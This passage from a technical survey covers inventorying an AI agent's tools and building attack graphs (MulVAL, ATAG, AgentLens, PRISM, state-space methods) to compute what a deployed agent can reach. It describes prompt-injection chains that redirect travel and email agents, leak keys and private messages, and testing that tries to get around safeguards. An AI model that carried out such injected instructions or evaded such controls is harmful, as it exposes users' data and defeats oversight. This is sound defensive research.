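All ten kinds of effect were already available from the first 43 tools. One of those tools, a shell that runs whatever commands the agent gives it, could produce five of the ten by itself. Removing tools by name took away only some kinds of effect, because the shell could still produce the rest.

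The 100 later tools may still add to what the agent can do, because the categories are broad. For example, "changing an external service" covers both a shared calendar and a payroll system. Of the 40 tools with that effect, 28 were loaded later. If the forbidden outcome is a change to one particular service, the analyst needs to know which services those 28 can change.

The numbers come from one session of one agent. The agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions, so the count would omit any power that a description didn't mention. The inventory also did not cover controls in the surrounding software, which could block individual calls or ask for approval. Takashita published the full list so that others can dispute the classification line by line.

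### How inventories fail

The coding agent's inventory was incomplete from the beginning because it left out the tools the agent loaded later. This kind of gap becomes visible when the agent calls a tool that isn't on the list, and by then the tool may already have done harm. An analyst can prevent this gap by listing everything the search operation could return, whether or not the agent has loaded it.

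Inherited accounts are harder to notice because the list of tools may be correct. A team can look for signs in the logs of the systems the agent uses, which may show the name of the agent's maker when somebody else made the request. The team can also give a test user very few permissions and check whether the agent will fetch something that the user could not open alone.

Servers can change after the analyst has listed them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public registry of MCP servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same. Many silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which may only be better wording. More worryingly, 370 servers kept their names but moved to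 a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but software that had already installed one of these servers received no notice and could not distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry does not store tool definitions, so its records cannot show whether a server has gained a tool. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and removed another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also tended to grow.

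As a precaution, teams commonly pin a server, which means fixing the version they will use. This helps, but a tool may behave differently even if its version number stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven changed their responses despite pinned versions, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. The ProbeID system stores a tool's responses when a team approves the tool and compares them with later ones. It can catch changes that affect the tested responses, but a tool could start sending private messages elsewhere and still give the same answers.

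### When to repeat the inventory

Hsu and colleagues propose that each profile should include a list of changes that cancel it. These ordinarily include:

- use of the agent in a new kind of work
- a new type of action with more serious consequences
- removal of a critical control
- a new owner
- new ways for agents to delegate to each other
- a change to the model, or the program around it, that could alter behavior the institution has tested

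New tools or broader credentials can also cancel a profile or narrow what it covers. Hsu and colleagues do not settle which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

When an agent gains a tool or a broader credential, the analyst should update the inventory and recompute the closure for the whole deployment, since Spera's proof shows that checking only the addition is not enough. The update is less urgent when the agent loses a tool, unless that tool was a safeguard. When the model changes, the analyst should recheck any step that depends on skill.

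The inventory also needs an expiry date, because a team can't act on a change it hasn't noticed. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent's profile expires after one month or at the first material change, whichever comes first. A month is a long time for a public MCP server, since half of the servers that changed in Kraishan's data first did so within a day. Kraishan recommends that agent software remember each server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package, warn the user if either changes, and ask for consent again before connecting to a server at a new host.

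*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of a registry, found that teams that save work by rechecking only the servers that have changed before will miss too many of the descriptions that go out of date. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text the reviewer saw, so that any edit cancels the approval, and also checking every server at regular intervals. The study covered only descriptions, and nobody has yet measured how often a team should recheck the live tools.

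## Writing down which steps are possible

To turn an inventory into an attack graph, an analyst needs rules about which steps are possible. These rules depend on whose steps the graph is meant to show.

### Choosing the actor

In an agent deployment, the actor could be an outsider who plants text for the agent to read, a malicious user who sends the agent requests, or the agent itself. The build-log example would have a different graph for each actor.

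| Actor | What the actor has at the start | Steps that make the key public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | A place to write text that the agent reads | Plant an instruction; get the agent to follow it; read the log; post a comment |
| Malicious user | The right to give the agent requests | Make a request; get the agent to comply; read the log; post a comment |
| The agent | Permission to read logs and post comments | Read the log; post a comment |

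The first two graphs contain a step in which somebody gets the model to cooperate. If the analyst judges that step impossible, everything after it drops out of the graph. The agent's own graph has no such step, so it comes closest of the three to measuring reachable power. However, it can leave out what other people do next. Once the key is public, an outsider could use it to log in somewhere else, and a graph of only the agent's steps would not include that login.

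The choice of actor can also change which flaws matter. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a program that works out what an attacker could reach in a computer network, and reports a test on part of a real network with 700 users. The actor was an attacker on the internet. The workstations had four known flaws, and MulVAL found that one of them would let this attacker reach private files, so the administrators fixed it. Only someone who already had access to the workstations could exploit the other three. The administrators trusted everyone with that access, so they left those flaws unfixed, which avoided restarting the machines. If the actor had been a malicious user, those three flaws would have mattered too.

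Most published work assumes an outside attacker. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, surveyed 70 kinds of attack graph and sorted them partly by whether they model an attacker, a defender or both. Wachter defines attackers as malicious and defenders as trying to keep the system in good order, so an agent that carelessly leaks a key is neither. The survey's running example, a malicious insider, is closer to an AI agent because both start with some access. Most published graphs of AI agents begin with someone feeding the agent harmful text. Takashita's inventory of a coding agent is an exception because it treats the agent as the actor and assumes that it may use any of its tools.

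### MulVAL's facts and rules

Researchers still use MulVAL, and several have extended it to new kinds of system. Its input consists of facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. This is a fact:

```
hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100003).
```

It means that the network allows the web server to contact the file server, using the protocol and number given at the end. The word "hacl" is short for "host access control list". This is a rule:

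```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", commas between conditions mean "and", and capitalized words are variables. The rule means that if somebody (P) can run code on one machine (H1), and the network allows that machine to contact a second one (H2), that person can contact the second machine. If an attacker can run code on the web server, and the network allows the web server to contact the file server, MulVAL can match H1 to the web server and H2 to the file server, and derive that the attacker can contact the file server. In Spera's notation, this is a step (S, T) with two conditions in S and one in T.

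Facts also define the actor. Ou and colleagues labelled their attacker "malicious", which the rules for exploiting software flaws require, and gave it full control of a machine on the internet. An analyst can model an insider by changing these starting facts and keeping the same rules.

The 2005 version of MulVAL had only 24 rules, because each one describes a general method of attack. Individual software flaws come in as facts from public databases, so a newly reported flaw usually doesn't require a new rule. This worked for flaws that let an attacker run code. But Ou and colleagues wrote no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the databases did not record which information was at risk. This gap is serious for AI agents, because a leak is often the main concern.

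Datalog itself suits agents fairly well. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses it to decide at runtime whether to allow an agent's action. Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single result. A rule can also follow a chain of any length, such as the route a piece of data took to reach the agent. MulVAL's graphs stay small because its rules only add conditions.

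### Adapting MulVAL to agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications where several agents work together. An analyst describes the application with nine kinds of fact.

| Fact | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| `inputAgent` | The agent receives the user's input |
| `outputAgent` | The agent produces the final text or action |
| `execCode` | The agent has a certain tool |
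| `hacl` | One agent communicates directly with another |
| `dataFlow` | Two agents exchange data indirectly, for instance through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | The agent runs on a certain model |
| `vulExists` | The model has a certain recorded weakness |
| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a certain safeguard |

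Two of the names come from MulVAL but have new meanings in ATAG. In MulVAL, "execCode" means that somebody can run any code on a machine, whereas in ATAG it links an agent to one tool. The rules that Gandhi and colleagues print never use "execCode" facts, and neither case study includes one. Their graphs therefore show which agents an attacker could manipulate, one after another, but not what each agent's tools and permissions would allow, so giving an agent a more powerful tool would not change the graph.

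The weaknesses come from a database that the researchers started because no public catalog matched attacks to particular versions of language models. Each record lists the attack, the technique, the model version it worked on, the kind of tool involved and that tool's permissions. It also lists the harm, the severity and, if the original source reported one, the success rate. In one record, an attack that plants a file in the documents a model consults succeeded 64% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

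Recording the version makes sense because an attack that works on one model may fail on the next. But the database had only 44 records for 37 versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks, so at least 30 versions had a single record. MulVAL can use only the facts it has, so if a team switches to an untested model, the weaknesses vanish from the graph along with every step that depends on them, and the application looks safer because evidence is missing. Ou and colleagues had a partial remedy for unknown software flaws. MulVAL can assume that one or two programs have undiscovered flaws and check whether the network would still be secure. Gandhi and colleagues do not report a similar test for models.

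ATAG's rules then chain the weaknesses together. In one set of three rules, the first agent is open to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, lacks an input filter, and runs on a model with a certain weakness. The second agent is exploitable if it receives messages from the first, can reach the internet, and runs on a model with another weakness. The third agent produces misinformation if it receives messages from the second, writes the final output, and runs on a model with a third weakness.

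Each rule names the specific attack it covers. ATAG has two rules for prompt injection, one for each case study, because each names a different attack. A new type of attack can therefore require a new rule as well as a new record, which loses much of the advantage of MulVAL's general rules. Language models may reduce this work. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) describes a system that uses them to draft rules for MulVAL, and SCAN-MCP uses a language model to propose the steps directly. The first system directs MulVAL toward goals that suit the services it has found, instead of computing everything reachable. That helps a security tester who needs one way in, but an analyst measuring reachable power needs the full set of reachable outcomes.

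ATAG also ranks attack paths. A weakness's score is based on its recorded success rate, and a step's score is the product of the scores of everything it needs. If several steps lead to the same condition, ATAG uses the highest score. It also multiplies in a score for the rule itself and continues to the end of the path. Multiplying success rates this way is reasonable only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Gandhi and colleagues give no scores for either case study, and the database has no success rate for at least one of the weaknesses they used.

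### ATAG's two case studies

The first application plans trips. One agent works out the destination from the traveler's request, a second researches it online, and a third writes the itinerary. The researchers added an instruction to the request that sent the second agent to a web page they controlled, and the finished itinerary directed the traveler to a place the attacker chose. ATAG's graph connects 12 facts through three steps to this outcome. Gandhi and colleagues do not explain how an attacker would alter a request that the victim writes, so it is unclear whether the attacker is an outsider or a user.

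The second application answers email. An orchestrating agent assigns work to four others, which fetch messages, categorize them, rank them by urgency, and write and send replies. In the attack, an outsider's first email got the application to reveal some of its internal instructions, and a second got it to send back details of private messages. The graph includes both outcomes.

The chain's starting point doesn't quite fit the attack, though. The chain begins with a prompt injection into the orchestrator, which ATAG lists as the agent that receives the user's input, while the outsider's text came in with the fetched mail. Giving the orchestrator an input filter would remove the whole chain from the graph, but a filter that checked only the user's requests would not stop the emails.

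Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. However, they had written rules for those same attacks, so the cases show that the language can express such chains but are little evidence of whether ATAG would find an unexpected one. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the cases also did not test how the graph changes between model versions. The researchers did not measure false alarms and left larger applications to future work.

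A typing error in the facts or rules could remove attack steps from an analysis, because Datalog matches names exactly. The printed listings call the research agent "travelResearch" in one fact and "travelRsrch" in another, and the email case has similar mismatches. Anyone who ran the listings as printed would get only the first step of each attack. The researchers probably shortened some names for the page, since their published graphs contain the full chains.

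### Building the graph from an agent's code

ATAG relies on somebody's description of the application, while *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from the agent's source code and configuration files. Each node is a component, such as a tool, a memory operation or the code that calls the model. A link means that one component calls another, passes data to it or controls when it runs.

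AgentLens then labels the components with their weaknesses and safeguards. It gets the weaknesses from public databases and from a language model that searches the code for ten categories of risk. It gets the safeguards, including any requirement for human approval, from the agent's prompts, configuration and permission checks. AgentLens keeps a path in the graph even if a safeguard is meant to block it, and tries to get around the safeguard when it tests the path later, so that it doesn't miss a path because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

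The search begins at each point where untrusted content can enter, such as a user's prompt, an uploaded file or a retrieved document, so it covers both outsiders and malicious users. From there, AgentLens follows links until it reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command, changing a file or querying a database. It drops any path contained in a longer one and keeps only one path from each group with the same entry point, end point and set of weaknesses. It can rank the remaining paths by severity and length, but Lv and colleagues tested them all. For each path, a language model wrote a test of up to five messages, which AgentLens ran on the real agent.

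AgentLens audited five popular coding agents, whose code ranged from 38,000 to 386,000 lines. It marked 535 components as weak but found only 70 paths to test. The number of weak components was a poor predictor of the number of paths. Goose had 303 weak components and 12 paths, while Aider had 60 and 19. Tests confirmed flaws on 44 of the 70 paths, and security experts reviewed the findings. Twelve of the flaws have since received entries in the public CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities. Half of those were code injections, and others let an agent read or change files outside its workspace. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average.

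Nobody knows how many flaws those five agents contain, so the 44 could be most of them or only a few. To estimate how many AgentLens misses, Lv and colleagues also ran it on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, found at most two of the 20 in each of three attempts without the rest of the system. The model may have seen public reports of these flaws during training, but its poor results when run by itself suggest that memory explains little of AgentLens's success. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 flaws, compared with three for AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, and none for Agent Audit, which only examines code. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three.

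These results are much stronger evidence than ATAG's case studies, because Lv and colleagues tested each path on software they had not written. They are weaker evidence that combining weaknesses matters. The average path contained about two weak components, but the average was exactly one for MetaGPT and 1.06 for Cline, so few of the flaws in those two agents could have depended on a combination.

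AgentLens also searches for single sequences of components. Its links do not record when a step needs two earlier results at once, whereas a MulVAL rule can list both as requirements. If a harmful step needs results that arrive by separate routes, AgentLens would show it as two unrelated paths or might miss it.

Li and colleagues search Agent-BOM's graph with a fixed list of entry points and general attack patterns, then trace each match forward to see whether it affects later actions, stored memories or other agents. An auditor can then follow the damage from a familiar type of attack, but the search would miss an attack that fits none of the patterns.

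### When a step depends on persuading a model

A model that reads a planted instruction may follow it on one occasion and ignore it on the next, whereas a firewall either allows a connection or blocks it. The simplest way to encode the model's behavior is to assume that any text can get through it, as in Miller's topology-based bound.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, measured how many false warnings this assumption produces. They studied programs that insert text into a prompt and then use the model's answer in a risky operation, such as running code or querying a database. Reviewers judged 353 pairs of inputs and operations, and decided that text controlled by an attacker could reach the operation in 110 of them. Assuming that everything gets through catches all 110 but also flags the other 243, so only 31.2% of the warnings are correct. Popular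 code-analysis tools such as CodeQL instead treat the model's answer as free of the attacker's influence, so they miss every route through the model.

PRISM, Xu and colleagues' proposed system, tries to do better by examining what the model does with each input. Its 25 labels range from copying the input word for word to ignoring it completely. Four of them mean that the input's content did not reach the model's answer: the model ignored the input, refused, lacked the context to use it, or lacked the ability. PRISM rules out a route if all of an input's labels are among these four. Otherwise, a language model reads the program's code to check whether the answer can reach the risky operation.

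The best version caught 93.6% of the real routes, and 72.5% of its warnings were correct. These rates imply about seven missed routes and 39 false alarms, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each. The labels ruled out only 7% of the full 8,119 inputs, so much of the improvement probably comes from reading the code.

A more basic problem is that PRISM's labels describe how the model tends to respond to plausible, ordinary inputs, not which steps the deployment allows. An attacker would choose the text more carefully. One of the four blocking labels is a refusal, so a step that the deployment allows may disappear from the graph because the model declined once.

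Xu and colleagues' test on OpenClaw shows that whether a flaw can be exploited depends heavily on the model. They tried to reproduce every prompt-injection flaw the project had marked as closed, running the old code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six could still be exploited, because the models' safety training blocked the rest. PRISM classified all six correctly, both before and after the developers' repairs. The other flaws were still in the old code, and could become exploitable again if someone ran it with a model less resistant to prompt injection.

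ATAG includes a persuasion step only if its database records a success on the same model, which reduces false alarms but omits attacks that nobody has recorded. AgentLens includes the step and then tests it. A success proves that the step is possible, but the 26 paths without a confirmed flaw might still work with different wording or more than five messages. An analyst can also give the step a probability, though somebody has to measure it first. For a forbidden outcome, the safest of these choices is to assume that persuasion succeeds, because the others can all leave out a step that is possible.

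### Tools that can do almost anything

Most tools have a few effects that an analyst can list. But a command line runs whatever the agent types, so its effects depend on the account it runs under, the programs on the machine and the systems it can contact. The agent can also write new programs, so no list of the command line's effects can be complete.

MulVAL treats running code as a single broad condition. Once someone can run code under an account, other rules add the consequences, including access to all the account's files and connections to every machine the network allows. Another rule lets an attacker who can change an account's files take over the account, because its owner might later run an altered program. Ou and colleagues thus treated an unsuspecting person's mistake as certain to happen. This approach rarely leaves out anything an attacker can do, but it exaggerates the attacker's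 abilities if a restriction on the account is missing from the facts.

Takashita instead described the coding agent's shell by its broad effects. These are the five that it could still produce if a team removed every other tool for them:

- writing files
- starting processes
- reaching the network
- changing the code repository
- reading secrets

The other five kinds of effect in his inventory, such as publishing something or contacting a person, required credentials that the shell did not have. Because the protection came from those missing credentials, giving the shell one more password could undo it without any change to the list of tools. Removing only the shell would have achieved even less, because other tools could still produce nine of the ten effects. Like the rest of the inventory, this analysis leaves out detail.

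A finer approach divides a general operation by what it acts on. Takashita tried this on a stock-trading application with an AI component that must never place orders or alter the record of a practice account. The component used one function to write both that record and its own activity log. Banning the function would also have stopped the logging, so he treated writing to each file as a separate capability. His checker traces every chain of function calls in the code and reports any part of the program that can reach a capability it should not have. The checker will not run if the code writes to a file the analyst has not listed.

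Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application. The checker found all eight, while the application's previous test, which searched one file for forbidden names, found two. On a second application, the checker first reported three routes to dangerous operations when there were 11, because the code used two features it could not yet follow. Takashita had to repair the checker.

This method works because a program's function calls are in its source code before it runs. But an agent writes its shell commands as it goes, so they can't be traced in advance. A team could replace the shell with narrower tools, each limited to certain files or services, but the agent then couldn't do some of the work it needed the shell for.

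AgentLens avoids the question by ending its search at the command line. Untrusted text reaching the command line is already a security problem, so stopping there makes sense for finding flaws to repair. It is less useful for measuring reachable power, because the search leaves out everything the agent could do with its commands.

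## Computing what can be reached, and how far it scales

Once an analyst has written down the starting conditions and the possible steps, a program can compute what the agent could reach. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the program tracks whole states or single conditions.

### State explosion

If an analyst describes a deployment with 20 true-or-false conditions, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and each extra condition doubles that number. Researchers call this growth "state explosion". A dependency graph of the same deployment needs 20 condition nodes plus a node for each step, and each extra condition adds only one condition node.

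The agent may not be able to reach every possible state. If all 20 conditions start out false and the agent can gain each one independently, it can reach all 1,048,576 states. If it has to gain them in a fixed order, it can reach only 21. Some early attack graphs grew even faster because they included a separate path for every order of steps. Twenty independent steps can happen in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, although the agent ends up with the same 20 conditions each time.

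### Searching every state

In 2002, security teams still drew most attack graphs by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) automated the work with model checking in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. A model checker takes a formal description of a system and tests whether the system has a certain property. Engineers had already used model checkers to find errors in computer circuits.

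For an attack graph, the property is

AG(¬unsafe)

which means that every state the system can reach is safe. If the property is false, an ordinary model checker outputs one sequence of steps that ends in an unsafe state. Sheyner and colleagues changed a model checker called NuSMV so that it would output all such sequences as a graph. The program works in three stages:

1. It finds every state that the attacker can reach from the start.
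2. It keeps the states from which some sequence of steps leads to an unsafe state.
3. It keeps the steps that lead from one of these states to another.

The researchers proved that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model, and only states and steps that are part of an attack. To save memory, the program stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent true-or-false functions, instead of listing the states one by one.

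The researchers tested the method on a small network with two machines behind a firewall. The attacker started outside and wanted full control of the machine that ran a database. They then enlarged the network and ran the program again.

| | Small network | Enlarged network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines, including the attacker's | 3 | 5 |
| Kinds of attack step | 4 | 8 |
| Yes-or-no values in each state | 91 | 229 |
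| States the attacker could reach | 101 | 6,190 |
| Running time | About 5 seconds | 2 hours |

In theory, 91 yes-or-no values allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states, but the attacker could reach only a tiny fraction of them. The graph of the enlarged network had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, and the attacker could still get to the goal from 96% of the reachable states. Model checking took five minutes of the two hours, and the program spent most of the rest building the graph. Better code could therefore have saved a lot of time, but it would not have reduced the number of states.

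A state graph can also handle conditions that become false. The attacker in the small network had to reach the goal without setting off an alarm. "No alarm has sounded" is true at the start, and some attack steps make it false. Because each state records whether this condition is true, the program could leave out every attack that would set off the alarm.

### What monotonicity saves

Ammann and colleagues argued that state graphs contain more information than an analyst needs. If an attacker never loses a condition once it is gained, the program can keep one growing list of those conditions instead of storing separate states. For Sheyner's enlarged network, this list would have at most 229 entries, one for each yes-or-no value.

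Their method begins with a forward pass that computes the closure in rounds, as in the build-log example. Whenever a step makes a condition true, the program also records the step and the round number next to that condition. If a later step can also make the condition true, the program records that step too.

Ammann and colleagues tried the method on a network much like Sheyner's small one, with three machines including the attacker's. They described it with 60 conditions and four general kinds of step. Three kinds involve a pair of machines, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to fill the two roles. The fourth involves one machine, so there are 3 × 9 + 3 = 30 specific steps in total. Only eight conditions change on the way to the goal.

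| Round | What the attacker gains |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary access to the first machine; full control of it; the ability to log in to each machine without a password from either of the other two (four conditions) |
| 2 | Ordinary access to the second machine |
| 3 | Full control of the second machine, which is the goal |

The program then works backward from the goal through the recorded steps. Ammann and colleagues listed three chains that reach the goal, with three, four and five steps. Only the four-step chain avoids the alarm. A chain can have more steps than there are rounds because several steps can happen in the same round.

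To see how the cost grows, let |A| be the number of conditions and |E| the number of specific steps. Every round except the last adds at least one condition, so there can be no more than about |A| rounds. In each round, the program may have to compare every step with every condition, which takes |A| · |E| operations. The total is at most on the order of

|A|² · |E|

For the example, this is 60² × 30 = 108,000 operations, while 60 conditions allow about 10¹⁸ states. Doubling the number of conditions and steps would multiply the number of operations by eight and square the number of states. The number of operations in the forward pass is polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the size of the problem, whereas the number of possible states grows exponentially.

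Ammann and colleagues discussed several attacks in which the attacker does lose something. One uses up a connection port on another machine, but a clever attacker can often switch the port back and forth between two uses. Another repairs the flaw it exploited, but by then the attacker already has access. A third stops a service, which an attacker with full control can usually restart. The researchers did not model attackers who get caught. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from courses for security testers, and had found none for which monotonicity was less plausible than in these examples. They acknowledged that this was "hardly a guarantee".

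### From 20 machines to thousands

In early 2005, attack graph tools could not yet handle large networks. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found none that had analyzed more than 20 machines. MulVAL could quickly determine whether an attack was possible, but at first it listed attack paths one at a time, and the number of paths exploded on a real network of 20 machines.

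Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) solved this in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* by having MulVAL record each use of a rule once, as a step node in a dependency graph. The rule for moving from one machine to another applies in the most ways, because it involves a pair of machines. A network of N machines has about N² pairs, so the number of nodes and links grows no faster than N².

Ou and colleagues estimated that the bound for Ammann's method could grow as N⁶, since the numbers of conditions and steps might both grow as N², although they called this very conservative. Going from 10 machines to 1,000 multiplies an N² bound by ten thousand and an N⁶ bound by a trillion.

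In tests on simulated networks, MulVAL produced complete attack graphs for 1,000 machines that could all contact each other, using nearly all of a desktop computer's 1 GB of memory. The running time grew faster than N² but slower than N³, where N is the number of machines, partly because looking up nodes took longer in bigger tables. When every machine was instead connected only to a central hub, the number of conditions the attacker could gain stayed the same as machines were added, because the only route to the target was through the hub.

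Ou and colleagues also ran Sheyner's program, which took about 15 minutes on a network of just ten machines with five flaws each and produced a graph with 10 million links. They used an older computer with less memory, so the times are not directly comparable, but the program's running time grew exponentially.

### NetSPA

MIT Lincoln Laboratory took a different approach with its NetSPA system. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, calculated that a full graph of every possible order of attack would have more than three million nodes for a simple network of ten machines. NetSPA can build three smaller kinds of graph:

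- **Host-compromised graph:** This includes each machine the attacker can take over, with one route to it. It is quick to build, but an analyst has to rebuild it to see what a repair would achieve.
- **Predictive graph:** This leaves out a step if the attacker could already have taken it earlier on the same path. It correctly predicts the effect of repairs, but it can become very large if the attacker has to pass through several firewalls.
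- **Node-predictive graph:** This combines machines that the attacker can take over from the same places. It is much smaller, but it no longer distinguishes between machines in a group.

In one test, combining machines reduced a graph from 18,403 nodes to five. The largest simulations used predictive graphs and ran on a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory.

| Simulated network | Machines | Total time |
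| --- | --- | --- |
| No internal firewalls; attacker can take over 5% of machines | 128,000 | 65 minutes |
| One site with a firewall and many smaller networks | 40,017 | 136 minutes |
| Five sites with firewalls | 40,085 | 96 minutes |

Lippmann and colleagues also tried NetSPA on three real networks with 200 to 3,400 computers, and each analysis took only a few minutes. Security scanners had typically found flaws on hundreds of computers. NetSPA usually narrowed these to fewer than ten that would let an outsider get further into the network, and administrators could check those by hand.

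A year later, Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) introduced another kind of graph, which grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network. Their program processed more than 50,000 simulated machines in under four minutes.

The choice of nodes still affects how large the graph gets. Mell and Harang (2015) pointed out that the number of nodes in the usual dependency graph can grow with the square of the number of machines. They designed a version in which it grows only in proportion to the number of machines. In a model of a working network with 5,968 nodes, their version had 94% fewer graph nodes and 64% fewer links.

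### Full state graphs on a computing cluster

Computers have become much more powerful since 2002, and Li and Hale (2025) returned to full state graphs in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*. They divided the work between the computers in a university's high-performance computing (HPC) cluster. Their simulated network had 150 computers, and 20% of them had a flaw. An attacker on the internet could take over a vulnerable server and then attack the workstations connected to it.

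The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 links, and took up 13.5 GB. Two computers in the cluster, each running 40 parallel threads, built it in 137 seconds. They spent 66 seconds exploring states and 69 seconds merging their two partial graphs. Adding a third or fourth computer made the whole process slower, because exploration took about as long as before and merging took longer. Li and Hale suggest several ways to speed up the merging, and some uses may not need a merged graph.

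The result is a big improvement on Sheyner's 6,190 states, but state explosion limits how much larger a graph a cluster can build. Thirty vulnerable computers could have produced more than a billion states, but this network produced far fewer because the attacker could reach a workstation only through its server. If the network had 20 more conditions that the attacker could gain independently, the graph would be about a million times bigger and would need roughly 14 petabytes. Doubling a cluster's memory makes room for only one more such condition.

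### When no general procedure exists

All these calculations begin with a fixed list of conditions, which allows only a finite number of states. A search will therefore always end, though it may take too long to be useful. If programs can keep creating new accounts and files, the search may never end.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied this more general problem. It represents access rights as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object they might access. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands can check whether certain rights are present, and then add or delete rights or create new rows and columns. The "safety problem" is whether a given user or program can ever acquire a particular right to an object.

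Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every such system. Rothstein's lecture *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (2005) outlines the proof, which uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The cells hold the machine's memory, and the commands carry out its instructions. One can design the system so that a certain right leaks exactly when the machine stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, so none can determine for every system whether the right will leak.

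Many particular systems can still be analyzed, and Harrison and colleagues identified some restricted kinds for which a procedure exists. In one kind, each command can make only a single change. Tripunitara and Li later found, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, that the proof about how hard this kind is to analyze had wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic.

Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the question has a fast answer, as *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, recounts. Researchers call it the take-grant model. It represents users, programs and files as nodes in a graph, with links for the rights between them. Two of the rights have special effects:

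- If A has the "take" right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.

In the simplest version, every node is a user or program willing to cooperate. Bob can get a right to a file if somebody already has that right and a chain of take and grant links connects that person to Bob, whichever way the links point. A computer can check this by visiting each node and link once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. This holds even if users can create any number of new nodes. Like Miller's topology-based bound, the test assumes that everyone will do whatever their rights allow.

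The speed comes from a few fixed rules for how rights spread. An analyst who adds another rule, such as one requiring a person to approve each transfer, is no longer using the same model. MulVAL and the systems based on it let analysts write their own rules, but these systems rely on a finite list of conditions.

An agent that can create accounts, write programs or start other agents has no obvious limit on what it might add to a system. An analyst can keep the list of conditions finite by using broad ones, such as "the agent controls an account it created", instead of listing every possible account. MulVAL does the same with its single condition for running code on a machine. With broad conditions, however, the graph cannot distinguish between two accounts covered by the same condition.

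### What an agent can lose

Ammann and colleagues defended monotonicity with examples of attackers who could recover what they lost or no longer needed it. Agents are different because developers often limit them with permissions that are meant to expire, and an agent may have no way to regain an expired permission.

As long as no step requires something to be false, a closure that ignores such losses contains everything the agent can reach, and possibly some things it can't. This is because the calculation lets the agent keep everything it gains, so every step in a sequence the agent could really carry out is still possible. The closure can still miss things the agent can reach if the analyst leaves something out of the list of conditions or steps.

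| What happens | What the closure assumes | Usual error | How an analyst could still miss a danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An approval expires | The approval lasts forever | Overstates reach | Leaving out the step that renews it |
| The agent spends a one-use token | The agent can use it again | Overstates reach | Leaving out a way to get another token |
| A budget runs out | There is always money left | Overstates reach | Ignoring the total of many small purchases |
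| Somebody revokes access | The agent keeps its access | Overstates reach | Forgetting what the agent gained before it lost access |

For expiring approvals, the error depends on how much the agent can do in the time allowed. An agent can make many calls in an hour, so an hour-long approval may hardly limit it, and the closure is then nearly right. If the approval expires after a minute and the dangerous step comes the next day, the closure raises a false alarm unless somebody renews the approval.

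One-use tokens cause a subtler problem, because the closure calculation leaves the agent with a token it has already used. Suppose an agent can use a token either to change a supplier's bank details or to approve a payment, and the forbidden outcome requires both. The real system has three states: the token is unspent, the details have changed, or the agent has approved the payment. No state combines the two actions, so the forbidden outcome is impossible. In the closure calculation, the agent can do both and reach it. The closure correctly includes each action by itself, but some of the conditions in it cannot be true together.

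Yes-or-no conditions represent budgets poorly because budgets involve amounts. If an agent has $500 to spend, "the agent can buy something" stays true in the closure even after the money is gone, which overstates the agent's reach. But suppose the forbidden outcome is spending more than $10,000, and the agent has a limit on each purchase but none on the total. The danger won't show up if the list has no condition for the total, because each purchase looks acceptable on its own. The same can happen when an agent collects private records one at a time.

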